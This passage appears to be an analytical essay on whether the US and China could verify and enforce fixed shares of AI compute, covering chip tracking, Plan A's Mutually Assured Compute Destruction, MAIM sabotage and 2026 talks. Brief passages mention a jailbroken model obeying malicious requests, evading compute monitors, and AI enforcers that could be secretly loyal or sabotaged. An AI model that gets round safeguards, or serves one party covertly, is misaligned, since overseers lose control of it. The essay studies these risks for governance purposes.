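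A fixed-share rule would make this problem worse, since its purpose is to measure relative power. Suppose a state that everyone thought had a 50 per cent chance of winning a war turned out to have only a 40 per cent chance. If the recurring prize were worth 20 and war cost the state 0.1, it could expect 7.9 from fighting instead of 9.9, and the rival would know that it could demand more. A state that suspected it was weaker than it looked would have good reason to keep inspectors out even if it had never cheated.

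The Cold War provides the most encouraging evidence. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks produced the SALT I agreement after satellites could monitor missile silos. Intermediate-range missiles were harder to monitor because they were small and mobile. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them at its own sites. The 1987 treaty had narrower inspections. American negotiators had devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles made there.

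Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Governments can therefore exaggerate the harm inspection would do them. This complicates the evidence from all three cases, because Coe and Vaynman rely heavily on what officials believed. The arms races in these settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the trade-off was not their only cause.

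### Technology with many uses

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) extend this theory by asking which technologies states can inspect safely. They rate 24 kinds of weapon and weapon platform on how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and on how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. The second property matters because inspectors checking a widely used technology will also see many other things.

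Nuclear technology is hard to classify as civilian or military, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. But it is isolated from most other activities, so governments have been willing to let inspectors look closely. Satellites were once easy to classify and had few uses. By the 1980s they had many, and a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also damage one. American and Soviet negotiators tried and failed three times to limit anti-satellite weapons. The Americans could not find a way to prove that the Space Shuttle was harmless, and an official report in 1984 warned that inspections would expose too much about other American systems.

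Vaynman and Volpe find five technologies that are both hard to classify and in wide use: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and modern space systems. The only agreement to limit any of them is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has major verification problems. They expect military AI to join this group and think attempts to control it will fail.

That forecast is well supported for a ban on military AI, because inspectors would have to look inside software to find out what it was for. It is less convincing for a cap on chips, because Vaynman and Volpe leave components such as microprocessors out of their study, and inspectors would not have to separate military from civilian uses if the cap treated every chip alike. Inspection could still expose a country to attack, because a list of all its data centres would show an enemy where to strike.

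Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states restrict how they use such technologies instead of which ones they own. A violation would be easier to see, but only after the damage was done. This might work for cyberattacks on hospitals, but it would not work for an AI system that gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage, because the victims might no longer be able to respond.

A broader ban can also be easier to verify than a narrow one. Coe and Vaynman point out that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, which would have made tanks easy to limit, but civilians would have lost everything they gained from cars and lorries. Closing every AI chip factory would be a similar choice today.

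### Finding the chips

The hardware behind frontier AI is relatively easy to find because training takes so much of it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) estimates that the compute needed for training has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* adds that the largest successful training run spread across many locations had reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale. Governments can observe large sites by satellite without permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found sites where visible construction did not match company announcements, so governments can use images to check official claims.

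Plan A relies mainly on tracking chips. As Astral Codex Ten describes it, the United States and China would find most existing chips in giant data centres and trace the rest through manufacturers' customer records. The AI Futures Project expects this search to locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Auditors from each country would then inspect the other's licensed data centres, or "whitesites", and check at the chip factories that new chips also went to whitesites.

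The project also has a more detailed but less precise estimate, which a reader quotes in the replies to *Additional research for Plan A*, a post about open questions in the scenario. If China began diverting chips a year before the deal, and both governments acted competently, the project estimates with 80 per cent confidence that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

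It matters whether such a percentage refers to the world's chips or to one country's. In the earlier example, the larger state had 75 units of compute and its rival 15. If the rival hid 1.5 per cent of its own chips, it would have about 0.2 undeclared units. If it hid 1.4 per cent of the combined total, it would have about 1.3, or 8 per cent of its declared holdings. Neither amount would change the two states' shares much if compute alone decided wars. The danger is that a state might use even a few undeclared chips to develop something decisive.

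The AI Futures Project calculates that this would take more than ten years. In the scenario, the secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips, while around 100 million are used for licensed AI research at the start of 2029. If progress depended only on compute, work that took the licensed researchers a month would take the secret project almost 17 years. If the secret project found algorithms five times as efficient, the same work would take just over three years.

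The estimate therefore depends on how quickly ideas reach people who are cheating. A secret project could read the research that Plan A makes companies publish. This is one reason the plan limits new algorithms more strictly than new chips. The team says its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that it is still very uncertain about them. It also thinks the risk would be much greater if the deal started later, when AI systems could already speed up AI research.

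The researcher Tom Davidson worries about the chips that inspectors can see, so better counting would not answer his objection. Plan A lets a huge stock of compute accumulate but forbids using it for the most dangerous research. Davidson compares this stock to "dry tinder" because governments could quickly redirect the chips if the agreement collapsed. A tighter cap on compute would reduce this danger and be easier to enforce.

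### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors have located a data centre, they still have to find out whether it is following the rules. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that for this they will need to know more than how much compute went into training a model, or how a site divides its chips between training new models and running existing ones. It expects the terms governments negotiate to depend largely on what they can verify.

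The tools for this work were much less mature in late 2026 than the tools for counting. In July, Scott Alexander estimated in his essay on Plan A that the necessary monitoring technology was one to two years away. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), published in April, proposes a way for a data centre to produce evidence of how it has used its chips, in a form its operator cannot alter. Inspectors could then check the operator's claims against that evidence. The method does not determine which uses should be legal, and it cannot find undeclared data centres.

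Such a system can deter cheating without being perfect. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* uses a principle from cryptography that cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the gain. If a state would lose ten times as much by getting caught as it would gain by cheating, any chance of detection above 10 per cent is enough.

That calculation assumes that an alarm means cheating. In the replies to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a critic argues that false alarms would undermine it. Suppose inspectors make 10,000 checks a year and one innocent check in a thousand sets off an alarm. They would get about ten false alarms a year, so a government caught cheating once could plausibly claim that this was another. The critic adds that training is harder to check than running a model day to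 day, because each training step depends on the ones before it and inspectors cannot easily repeat a random sample. This is a problem for a pause, which needs to control training most of all.

Close monitoring would also expose a great deal. The critique that asks whether *AI 2040* is actually a deal points out that if most businesses and political campaigns come to rely on AI, anyone who can read what passes through the data centres can watch almost everything. Plan A would guarantee that data centres keep no record of users' requests on at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, but would allow up to 100 billion without that guarantee, a million times as many. Kokotajlo replied that the plan would still work reasonably well with much more privacy, and that the alternatives could lead to worse surveillance.

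The critique mainly concerns governments spying on their own citizens, but a rival's auditors would create a version of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. The same data centre might be used to design medicines and plan military logistics. Both governments might accept monitors that reported only whether a rule had been broken, as the missile sensor did. Such a monitor is harder to design for AI because experts may disagree about whether a new training method is dangerous, whereas a banned missile has a known size and shape.

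The same disagreement could make the evidence hard to act on. The critique compares AI with nuclear deterrence, which works partly because each side can detect a missile launch by radar and knows that the other can too. With AI, the warning might come from a panel of experts who disagree. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* says the plan's main weakness is the conduct of the people in charge, and its author adds in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* that leaders may see clear evidence and still explain it away.

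## What would happen to a state that broke the rule?

No authority stands above the great powers, so the other parties would have to punish a violator themselves. Their simplest threat is to stop cooperating. Suppose two states choose each year whether to keep to the rule. A state gets c in a year when both comply, and d in a year when it cheats and its rival does not. Once the rival finds out, cooperation ends and the state gets q every year from then on. If it values each year at δ times the one before, it will comply as long as

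δ ≥ (d − c)/(d − q)

If c is 5, d is 8 and q is 2, then δ must be at least 0.5 for a state to comply. A state with a δ of 0.9 gets 50 in total by complying forever and 26 by cheating, so it complies. A state with a δ of 0.4 gets 8.3 by complying and 9.3 by cheating, so it cheats.

The threat of punishment is weaker if the rival is slow to notice cheating. A state that could cheat for five years before the punishment began would comply only if its δ were at least 0.87. If it could cheat for ten years, its δ would have to be at least 0.93.

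Punishment also has to last more than one year, even though both states would gain by restoring the deal sooner, since each gets 2 a year instead of 5 while it continues. If states expected punishment to end after one year, no state that discounted the future at all would comply. If they expected it to last two years, a δ of 0.62 would be enough for them to comply.

### Breaches that nobody can punish

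This reasoning fails if cheating can bring a decisive strategic advantage. A state that dominates its rival after a single breach keeps getting 8 every year and is never punished. Forethought, whose idea of proportional growth relies on retaliation, accepts that sanctions and damage to its reputation would not matter to such a state.

Even a moderate chance of dominance could make a state cheat. Suppose a breach has a 25 per cent chance of being decisive, and the usual punishment follows if it is not. The state then complies only if its δ is at least 0.67. If the chance is 40 per cent, the threshold is 0.83, and at 50 per cent no amount of patience is enough.

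When cheating has a more than 50 per cent chance of success, patience makes it more attractive, because a patient state puts more value on permanent dominance. At 60 per cent, a state with a δ of 0.5 gains 3.6 by cheating, while one with a δ of 0.9 gains 8.4. The governments most likely to want a pause lasting centuries would therefore also be the most tempted to cheat when they would probably succeed.

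### War as the final penalty

Most breaches would not be decisive, but even an ordinary one would be hard to deal with. If a state that owes yearly transfers stops making them and ignores every protest, its rival must either fight while the odds are still close to even or bargain later from a weaker position, just as it would without the rule. The final sanction against a state that outgrows its share is therefore the preventive attack that the rule was meant to make unnecessary.

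The rule can still make that attack less likely. Under it, each government knows what would provoke its rival, and the threat of war may deter it from cheating. If a government does cheat, regular accounts allow its rival to detect the breach while the shift in power is still small.

But it is hard to make a credible threat of war over a small breach. Suppose two equal states share a recurring prize worth 20 in total, and a war would cost each of them 3. A state that fights now can expect 0.5 × 20 − 3 = 7. If it does nothing, and its later share of the prize matches its chance of winning, it gets less than 7 only if its rival's chance of winning rises by more than 15 percentage points. A rival that took two points at a time could gain a lot before any single step seemed worth a war.

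### Penalties short of war

The parties therefore need smaller penalties for smaller breaches. Under Plan A, governments would handle most disputes through ordinary diplomatic pressure. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo's examples are tariffs, extra controls and not inviting a country to the next Olympics.

An obvious penalty under a fixed-share rule would be to reduce the violator's share, but this could cause a war. Suppose two states are equally likely to win a war, the prize is again worth 20, each year is worth 0.95 of the one before, and war costs each side only 0.1. Breaking the rule cuts the violator's chance of winning from 50 to 40 per cent the following year. The violator would get 9.9 by attacking before the penalty took effect and at most 8.5 by accepting it. It would accept a cut of up to about 2.7 points, but a larger one would make it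 a declining state with a motive for preventive war.

Penalties that take wealth instead of power avoid this problem. Each party could deposit money with a neutral country and forfeit it if it broke the rule. The impatient state in the first example, with a δ of 0.4, gained 1 by cheating. A deposit of 2.5, forfeited a year later, would be just enough to stop it. But the neutral country would have to withstand pressure from a great power that wanted its money back.

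Assets that a state happens to keep abroad are a weaker guarantee. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, but Russia continued its war in Ukraine. The case shows that a government with important aims may accept a very large financial loss. It doesn't show how well an agreed deposit would work, because Russia had not posted the money as a bond.

Other parties could also suspend the violator's access to technology. A supplier can cut off AI systems that run in its own data centres almost at once, but an embargo on new chips takes years to have its full effect. Both measures work best against a country that depends on others, and a country able to outgrow the rest of the world is likely to be the least dependent.

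### The end of New START

Enforcement can weaken before limits disappear, as happened with New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for inspections, which stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, although it said it would keep to the limits. The United States responded by withholding information of its own.

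Each side answered the other's non-compliance with its own, which is the kind of retaliation meant to sustain cooperation in the repeated game. It did not bring the inspectors back, and both governments knew less about each other as a result. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement.

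In theory, an agreement with a known end can unravel from the start. Neither party has a reason to comply in the last year, since no punishment can follow. Both then have nothing to lose by cheating the year before, and so on back to the beginning. Forethought also warns that parties may race for a stronger bargaining position as the end approaches. New START did not unravel in this way. American officials found no large-scale breach of its numerical limits.

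One reason may be that a few hundred extra warheads would have gained either country very little. If one had gone from 1,550 to 2,000 while the other stayed at 1,550, its share of their combined total would have risen from 50 to 56 per cent. But the country with fewer warheads could still have destroyed the other. The same shift in compute might matter far more, especially if it let a state reach superintelligence first.

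States can agree to review a deal without letting it lapse. Forethought suggests negotiating in stages, with each agreement covering perhaps 20 years and committing the parties to negotiate the next one near its end. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew what the continent's resources would be worth. But a party that had grown stronger by the review could demand better terms, so the parties would need to keep their power shares constant throughout each stage. Otherwise, they would fear decline again as each review approached.

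### Mutually Assured Compute Destruction

Plan A is designed for the possibility that the deal will collapse. Its parties build huge numbers of chips during the slowdown, so if the deal broke down, perhaps over Taiwan, they could end up racing to superintelligence with far more compute than they started with. Under what the plan calls Mutually Assured Compute Destruction, each side could destroy the data centres the other had built since the deal began.

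The plan makes this possible in two ways. New American chips would need regular coded messages from China to keep working, and new Chinese chips would need messages from the United States. In case somebody found a way round the codes, the United States would also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country's forces could easily overrun the other's sites, and the owners would presumably destroy their chips before the enemy arrived.

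Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that the plan could work without this mechanism but would be riskier. Frightened governments might fire missiles at each other's data centres anyway, and a strike on a site near Washington could start a world war. Destroying chips by remote control, or in a third country, would be a less dangerous way to stop a rival. Kokotajlo wants destroying them to remain so expensive that nobody would do it over a trade dispute.

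The host countries would make their own decisions. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan treats them as convenient geography instead of as sovereign actors, and that vulnerability does not necessarily produce stability. One reader quoted in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* cannot imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres. Mowshowitz, who wrote that survey, does not think this is an especially hard part of the plan if the economics work. If these countries refused, Kokotajlo would choose others. He expects some to volunteer because they would gain money and power over AI, including the ability to destroy the data centres. But giving hosts that ability would increase the number of parties who could end the deal.

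The destruction would also affect the two rivals unequally. Tom Davidson reports in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that in the scenario, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20 per cent. Each also keeps chips in "cold storage", where the other cannot destroy them. These reserves match what each country held before the deal, when the United States had 80 per cent of the world's compute and China had 8 per cent.

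If only the reserves survived, China's share of the two countries' combined compute would fall from 36 to 9 per cent. The penalty in effect restores the old baseline, which is much worse for China. An American government that cared more about relative power than about its economy could see an advantage in letting the deal collapse.

### Dry tinder

Davidson's main criticism is that the "dry tinder" of accumulated compute would make an eventual race faster. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Davidson uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes AI research about five times as fast. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower figure of about three times. The table shows how long a year's progress towards superintelligence would take under each assumption.

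| Deal collapses in | Compute compared with 2030 | Five times as fast per tenfold increase | Three times as fast per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 15 days | 41 days |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours | 4.5 days |

The shortest times, such as 14 hours, are probably unrealistic. A reader replying to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that some research takes a fixed amount of time. If an experiment needs a week to produce results, more chips will not produce them sooner. But even 41 days would be dangerous, because governments would have little time to understand what was happening and agree on a response.

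Published algorithms that governments had banned as too dangerous would accumulate along with compute, and a state that broke the deal could immediately start using all of them. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to try. Each might then fear that another would move first, which would give it a reason to move first itself.

Davidson doubts that the threat of destruction would prevent this. The other side might take days to detect a breach, and the violator could copy its model weights elsewhere before losing its data centres. It might also have disabled the shutdown codes or flown in troops to defend the sites. If Europe had caught up too, China might be able to reach some European data centres that the United States could not, and the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

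Davidson's greatest concern is that a government able to destroy its rival's compute might decide not to. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that launches an attack expects one in return. Under Plan A, a country that breaks the rules by racing to superintelligence has not yet destroyed anything, so its rival would have to strike first and lose its own data centres in retaliation. To stop the violator from quickly rebuilding, the rival would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

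Suppose a country rates the harm from losing all this at 30, and the harm from a rival's superintelligence at 100 if it led to conquest or a loss of control. The country would destroy the compute only if it thought the chance of either outcome was above 30 per cent. A violator could therefore take considerable risks without provoking a response, particularly if it could persuade others that its system was safe.

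Kokotajlo largely accepts this. He describes a future in which a new president strongly favours AI and, after real progress on safety, some American companies start letting their AI systems improve themselves. Foreign governments are worried, but not enough to wreck the world economy, so he says they would hope for the best. He still prefers this to the present situation, because there would have been years to study the risks. Governments that expected to be conquered would also have a strong reason to act.

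This reply is more convincing about conquest than about accidents. A government that expects to lose its independence has little reason to protect its data centres. But several governments could underestimate the chance of losing control of AI, and the threat of destruction would not correct their estimates.

Davidson would instead start by banning new chips and chip factories while letting software improve slowly. If that deal collapsed, the parties would need time to build more compute. They could also switch to adding hardware later, whereas a country that already had it would be very reluctant to destroy it. Davidson is interested in versions that do more to preserve the current balance of AI power, because Plan A lets China nearly catch up with the United States.

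Kokotajlo says this is a reasonable alternative that he would be happy with. But he points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and he thinks new kinds of AI are more dangerous than extra copies of familiar ones. More compute would also let developers use safer but less efficient methods. Davidson agrees that adding hardware is probably the safer way to make AI more capable, and that better software would be more likely to leak to secret projects. They mainly disagree about how long a deal would last. The longer the parties expect it to hold, the less the dry tinder matters.

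### Deterrence by sabotage

States could threaten each other's AI projects without any such deal. Forethought cites the idea of "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025. Each great power would threaten to sabotage its rivals' AI projects, with anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, to deter them from trying to dominate through AI. To keep this stable, governments would build data centres far from cities, let rivals see some of what happened inside, and explain in advance how they would escalate.

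Mowshowitz describes Plan A's mechanism as a version of MAIM. The main difference is that under Plan A the parties agree to make their new data centres easy to destroy, whereas MAIM relies on each state's ability to get past its rival's defences. MAIM therefore needs less cooperation but leaves each side less certain that its threat would work. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz finds MAIM interesting but notes that several assumptions must hold for it to be necessary and for it to be enough.

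Sabotage would mostly delay a state that broke the rule. *Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* models how long strikes could prevent a country from completing a training run of a given size. Partial strikes might achieve little. If a country's compute doubles every six months, destroying half of it causes a delay of six months, and destroying 90 per cent causes one of about 20 months. The delay would be shorter if the country's chip factories survived and could replace the losses faster.

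A state that used sabotage to enforce fixed shares could match its response to the breach. If a rival entitled to 100 units of compute had built 110, the state could disable ten. But the rival might not believe that the attack would stop there, and would probably hide and defend its remaining chips, making the next breach harder to detect. Sabotage is also a limited form of preventive attack, so a rule that relied on it would make such attacks routine.

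### Could AI systems enforce the rule?

Governments might hesitate to carry out a threat that would ruin their own economies, so some proposals leave the decision to machines. Davidson suggests that very reliable AI systems could bomb data centres without human approval when they detected a violation. Forethought compares this to "Dead Hand", a Soviet system meant to ensure nuclear retaliation even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. An AI version could respond to a small breach with a small penalty.

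Automatic punishment prevents hesitation but makes errors more dangerous. If a system had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of attacking by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken attack would be about 10 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a thousand years. A long pause would need an extremely low error rate.

Rivals could also build an enforcer together. Forethought imagines an impartial military that is strong enough to deter either side from breaking the deal and is controlled by AI systems both sides helped design. If humans ran such a force, capturing it would become the most important contest in politics. Forethought thinks this might be less of a problem with AI systems if both sides could check the systems' motives and neither could tamper with them.

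A more ambitious argument is that such enforcers could end preventive war for good. A rising state cannot guarantee how it will act once it is stronger, but it could hand its weapons to AI systems that would follow agreed rules indefinitely. The American states did something similar when they gave a federal government control of military force. Small agreements would tend to grow into larger ones, because rivals that had agreed on terms would rather settle the balance of power permanently than leave it open to challenge.

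The parties would not need to trust the enforcer completely. Suppose two equal states would each get half of a prize worth 20, but either would get nothing if the enforcer were secretly loyal to its rival. If a war would cost a state 3, it should accept the enforcer as long as the chance of betrayal is below 30 per cent. If a war would cost it only 0.1, the chance must be below 1 per cent.

Even so, the risk might be hard to reduce enough. Inspecting a model's weights does not by itself reveal how the model will behave, and one side could subtly sabotage a system that both had trained. Any tool for detecting sabotage would need checking too. Forethought adds that leaders may find these arrangements too strange and untested to rely on. Supporters reply that governments will already use AI to run their armed forces by then, and may trust the same systems to negotiate and enforce a settlement.

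The enforcer might also come too late. Advanced AI might shift the balance of power faster than it helped rivals reach agreement, and one of them could gain a decisive advantage first. A government that feared this might attack during the talks. Even a successful settlement would reflect the distribution of power on the day it took effect. AI systems loyal to a few leaders could then enforce those leaders' claims against everyone else, including their own citizens.

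## Who would accept fixed shares, and measured from what starting point?

A fixed-share rule needs a baseline, the measured starting distribution from which the parties set their shares. Governments would argue hard over the baseline because it could determine how much power each had for decades or centuries. Abecassis and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. Other measures give very different results.

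| Share of world total (per cent) | United States | China | EU | Everyone else | US part of the US-China total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute | 75 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 83 |
| Output at market exchange rates | 26 | 17 | 18 | 39 | 61 |
| Output adjusted for local prices | 15 | 20 | 14 | 51 | 43 |
| Population | 4 | 17 | 5 | 73 | 20 |
| Nuclear warheads | 42 | 5 | 2 | 50 | 90 |

The figures for output, population and warheads are rounded estimates for 2025, so some rows do not add up to 100. The warhead counts include retired weapons.

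The United States does best if the parties count warheads or chips. China does best if they count population, or output adjusted for its lower prices. The EU does best if they count output at market exchange rates. Russia has about 45 per cent of the world's warheads but only about 2 per cent of its output, so it would want to count warheads. India has 18 per cent of the world's people and little AI compute, so it would want to count people.

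Even a count of chips depends on how the parties assign them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on American and Chinese competition in AI, cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres. Counting by location would credit those chips to the host countries, while counting by user would credit them to China.

The date on which shares are measured also affects who would accept them. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China if it tightened its export controls, compared with about five times in 2025. That would raise the American share of the two countries' total from 83 to 92 per cent. The United States may therefore gain by waiting, and China by signing early. If the parties announced a future measurement date, both would have a reason to build as much as possible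 before it. If China doubled its compute from 15 units to 30 while the United States stayed at 75, China's share would rise from 17 to 29 per cent, and it would keep that larger share under the rule. A past date would prevent this rush, but the parties would have to agree on which one.

Bargaining theory rules out many of these baselines, because a treaty that moved power shares far from their current levels would itself create a declining state. Suppose the United States had a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and a treaty that allocated power by population would cut this to 20 per cent a year later. With the recurring prize worth 20, each year worth 0.95 of the one before, and war reducing each side's payoff by 3, the United States could expect 9 from attacking before the cut but at most 7.7 from accepting it, even if it set all the later terms. A safe baseline therefore has to stay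 fairly close to the existing balance of power, even if that balance is unfair.

### Insurance against losing everything

Rivals might agree on equal shares if neither knew which would win. Forethought compares such a deal to insurance, which people can buy only before lightning strikes their house. In its example, the United States and China each hold 10 units of resources. Without a deal, each has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage and ending up with 10,000 units, while the other falls to 1.

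Forethought assumes that each power cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls, so its utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources. Winning gives a utility of 4 and losing gives 0, so the gamble has an expected utility of 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give each power 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

If the American chance of winning is p, the gamble is worth 10^(4p) guaranteed units to the United States and 10^(4(1−p)) to China. Both prefer an even split to the gamble if p is between about 0.08 and 0.92. Outside that range they could still agree on an unequal split, but at p = 0.99 the United States would insist on at least 91 per cent.

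Forethought also argues that the two powers should sign early. The surplus from a deal is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side has received the least it would accept. Suppose the odds are even today, but next year's news will move them to 90-10 in favor of one side or the other. The surplus will then fall from 9,800 units to 6,016. A side that is already ahead may want to hold out, but the other can offer it a larger share to sign now.

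These results depend heavily on how much governments dislike risk. The table applies different assumptions to the same gamble.

| How utility depends on resources | Sure amount as good as the gamble at even odds | Values of p at which both prefer an even split |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 100 | 0.08 to 0.92 |
| Square root | 2,550 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| Linear | 5,000.5 | None |

With linear utility, the gamble is worth half a unit more than an even split, because the loser keeps its 1 unit. The powers then gain nothing from insurance, so a deal makes sense only if it avoids the losses from a race or a war, as in Fearon's model. If the contest destroyed a tenth of the prize, both powers would accept an even split when p is between about 0.44 and 0.56.

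It is hard to say which row best describes a real government. Most governments probably fear ruin more than they want to dominate the world, which suggests logarithmic utility. But a leader who wanted to spread an ideology as widely as possible might value resources almost linearly. Forethought's example also assumes that each power cares only about its own resources. A government that disliked its rival's gains as much as it valued its own would gain nothing from an even split under either kind of utility.

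The American lead makes an even split less likely. If each country's chance of winning equalled its share of their combined compute, the American chance, p, would be 0.83. With logarithmic utility, the United States would still prefer an even split to a race. With square-root utility, it would demand at least 70 per cent, or 84 per cent if its compute lead grew to 11 to one.

The two governments would also have to roughly agree on the odds. If each thought it had a 95 per cent chance of winning, each would demand at least 6,310 of the 10,000 units even with logarithmic utility, so no division could satisfy both.

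### Catching up or staying ahead

Under Plan A, China's share of combined US and Chinese compute rises from 9 to 36 per cent by 2040, so China gets more than it would if its share were fixed at the starting level. China could also learn from the research that American companies would have to publish. A Chinese government that thought it was losing the race would have good reason to accept. The United States would be much harder to persuade, because it would have to give up most of its lead in exchange for the safety gained by slowing down.

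In May 2026, Anthropic argued for keeping that lead. It wants the United States to close loopholes in its export controls and stop Chinese companies from copying American models, and thinks this could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Its main reason is political. It expects the countries that build the best AI to shape the rules for using it, and fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use AI to automate repression.

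Anthropic also thinks a large American lead would make AI safer. When companies are closely matched, they have less time to test their models, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic adds that safety practices are weaker in China. In one American government evaluation, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but thinks they will be most productive if the United States has a large advantage.

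A lead might well give American companies more time, although Anthropic would also benefit commercially from restrictions on its Chinese competitors. Anthropic's expectation that an overwhelming American advantage would deter aggression is more doubtful. It might deter an attack once it existed, but a rival that saw it coming would have a reason to act first.

*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that by September, Anthropic was also saying the world would benefit from a verifiable way for the industry to slow down together. This is compatible with its earlier position if democracies build their lead first and negotiate afterwards. But a fixed-share rule signed then would set its baseline when China was furthest behind.

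### Talks in late 2026

Neither the US nor China has proposed anything like fixed shares. In early September, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, ruled out a pause, saying China would not join. President Trump has resisted a slowdown because it would help China catch up, as Sedensky (2026) reports in *Bessent*. After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026) reported that both had rejected calls to slow down.

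The dialogue they set up has a narrower purpose. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes plans to exchange methods for testing models and to communicate about serious incidents, without any commitment to slow development. On 19 November, the presidents met again in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that American companies needed to keep their technological lead. That same week, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the leaders expected to meet again in December, with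 the chip disputes still unresolved.

Fixed shares would also be difficult for China to accept. Before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV published two conditions that many observers took to be the government's own. The first was that the United States should distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition, and the second was that any rules should apply equally to American companies. A fixed-share rule could meet the second condition but could hardly meet the first, because it treats one country's faster growth as a security threat. Beijing already regards American chip controls as an attempt to hold back its development, and it might see a cap based on 2025 compute the same way.

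### Locking in inequality

Poorer countries would have even more reason to object. The countries outside the United States, China and the EU have about 73 per cent of the world's people but only about 5 per cent of its AI compute. The average American has more than 200 times as much compute as the average person in these countries. If the world's compute grew 100-fold under a fixed-share rule, theirs would too, but this ratio would stay the same.

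The rule could exempt countries too weak to threaten a great power. If everyone outside the three largest holders doubled their compute, the American share would fall only from 75 to 71 per cent, and the ratio between the United States and China would not change. The exemption would therefore make the rule much fairer with little loss to the strongest states. But a country as large as India might eventually outgrow it, and the great powers would then have to let that country join them or tell it to stop growing. Many states objected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it created a similar division.

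Fixed shares also conflict with the purpose of a pause, because they would settle who holds power before the deliberation began. AI enforcers that could uphold the rule indefinitely would make a bad baseline permanent.

Forethought replies that a deal between two powers would leave the future more open than a victory for one of them. People could compare two political systems, and each power could trade with the other over what it valued most. This argument is convincing if the alternative is domination by a single state, but weaker if a pause could prevent domination without fixing anyone's share.

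Forethought itself worries that people will make early deals they later regret. Its example is Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with very high inflation, sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, which made a few insiders extremely rich. A poor country's government might similarly sign away a future share without understanding its value.

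One safeguard would be to limit what an early deal covers. Forethought suggests that people might stake no more than, say, 10 per cent of their eventual claim on future resources, and that states might share only certain kinds of resources. States could, for example, fix their shares of chips and weapons on Earth but leave resources in space for later generations to divide.

### Reviews that restart the race

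Scheduled renegotiation would give excluded countries another chance and let everyone correct mistakes. But if a state's new share depends on its strength at the time of the review, it will want to be as strong as possible by then.

This temptation to race grows as the review approaches. Suppose a state could enter the next 20-year stage with five extra percentage points of power, giving it an extra 0.05 of the prize each year. If it values each year at 0.95 of the one before, this gain is worth 0.64 on the day of the review but only 0.23 twenty years earlier. If building up in secret means a loss equivalent to 0.4, including the risk of punishment, the state has no reason to start until about nine years before the review. Its rival can make the same calculation and may decide to start first.

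More frequent reviews would give states less reason to race for each one. The same five points would be worth 0.23 on the day of the review if they lasted five years, but 0.92 if they lasted 50. This advantage would be smaller if a state could keep its gains from one review at the next.

The parties could also base new shares on average holdings over the whole stage. A state that doubled its capacity for the last year of a 20-year stage would raise its average by only 5 per cent. Earlier gains would raise it more, so the parties would still need caps or transfers to control growth between reviews.

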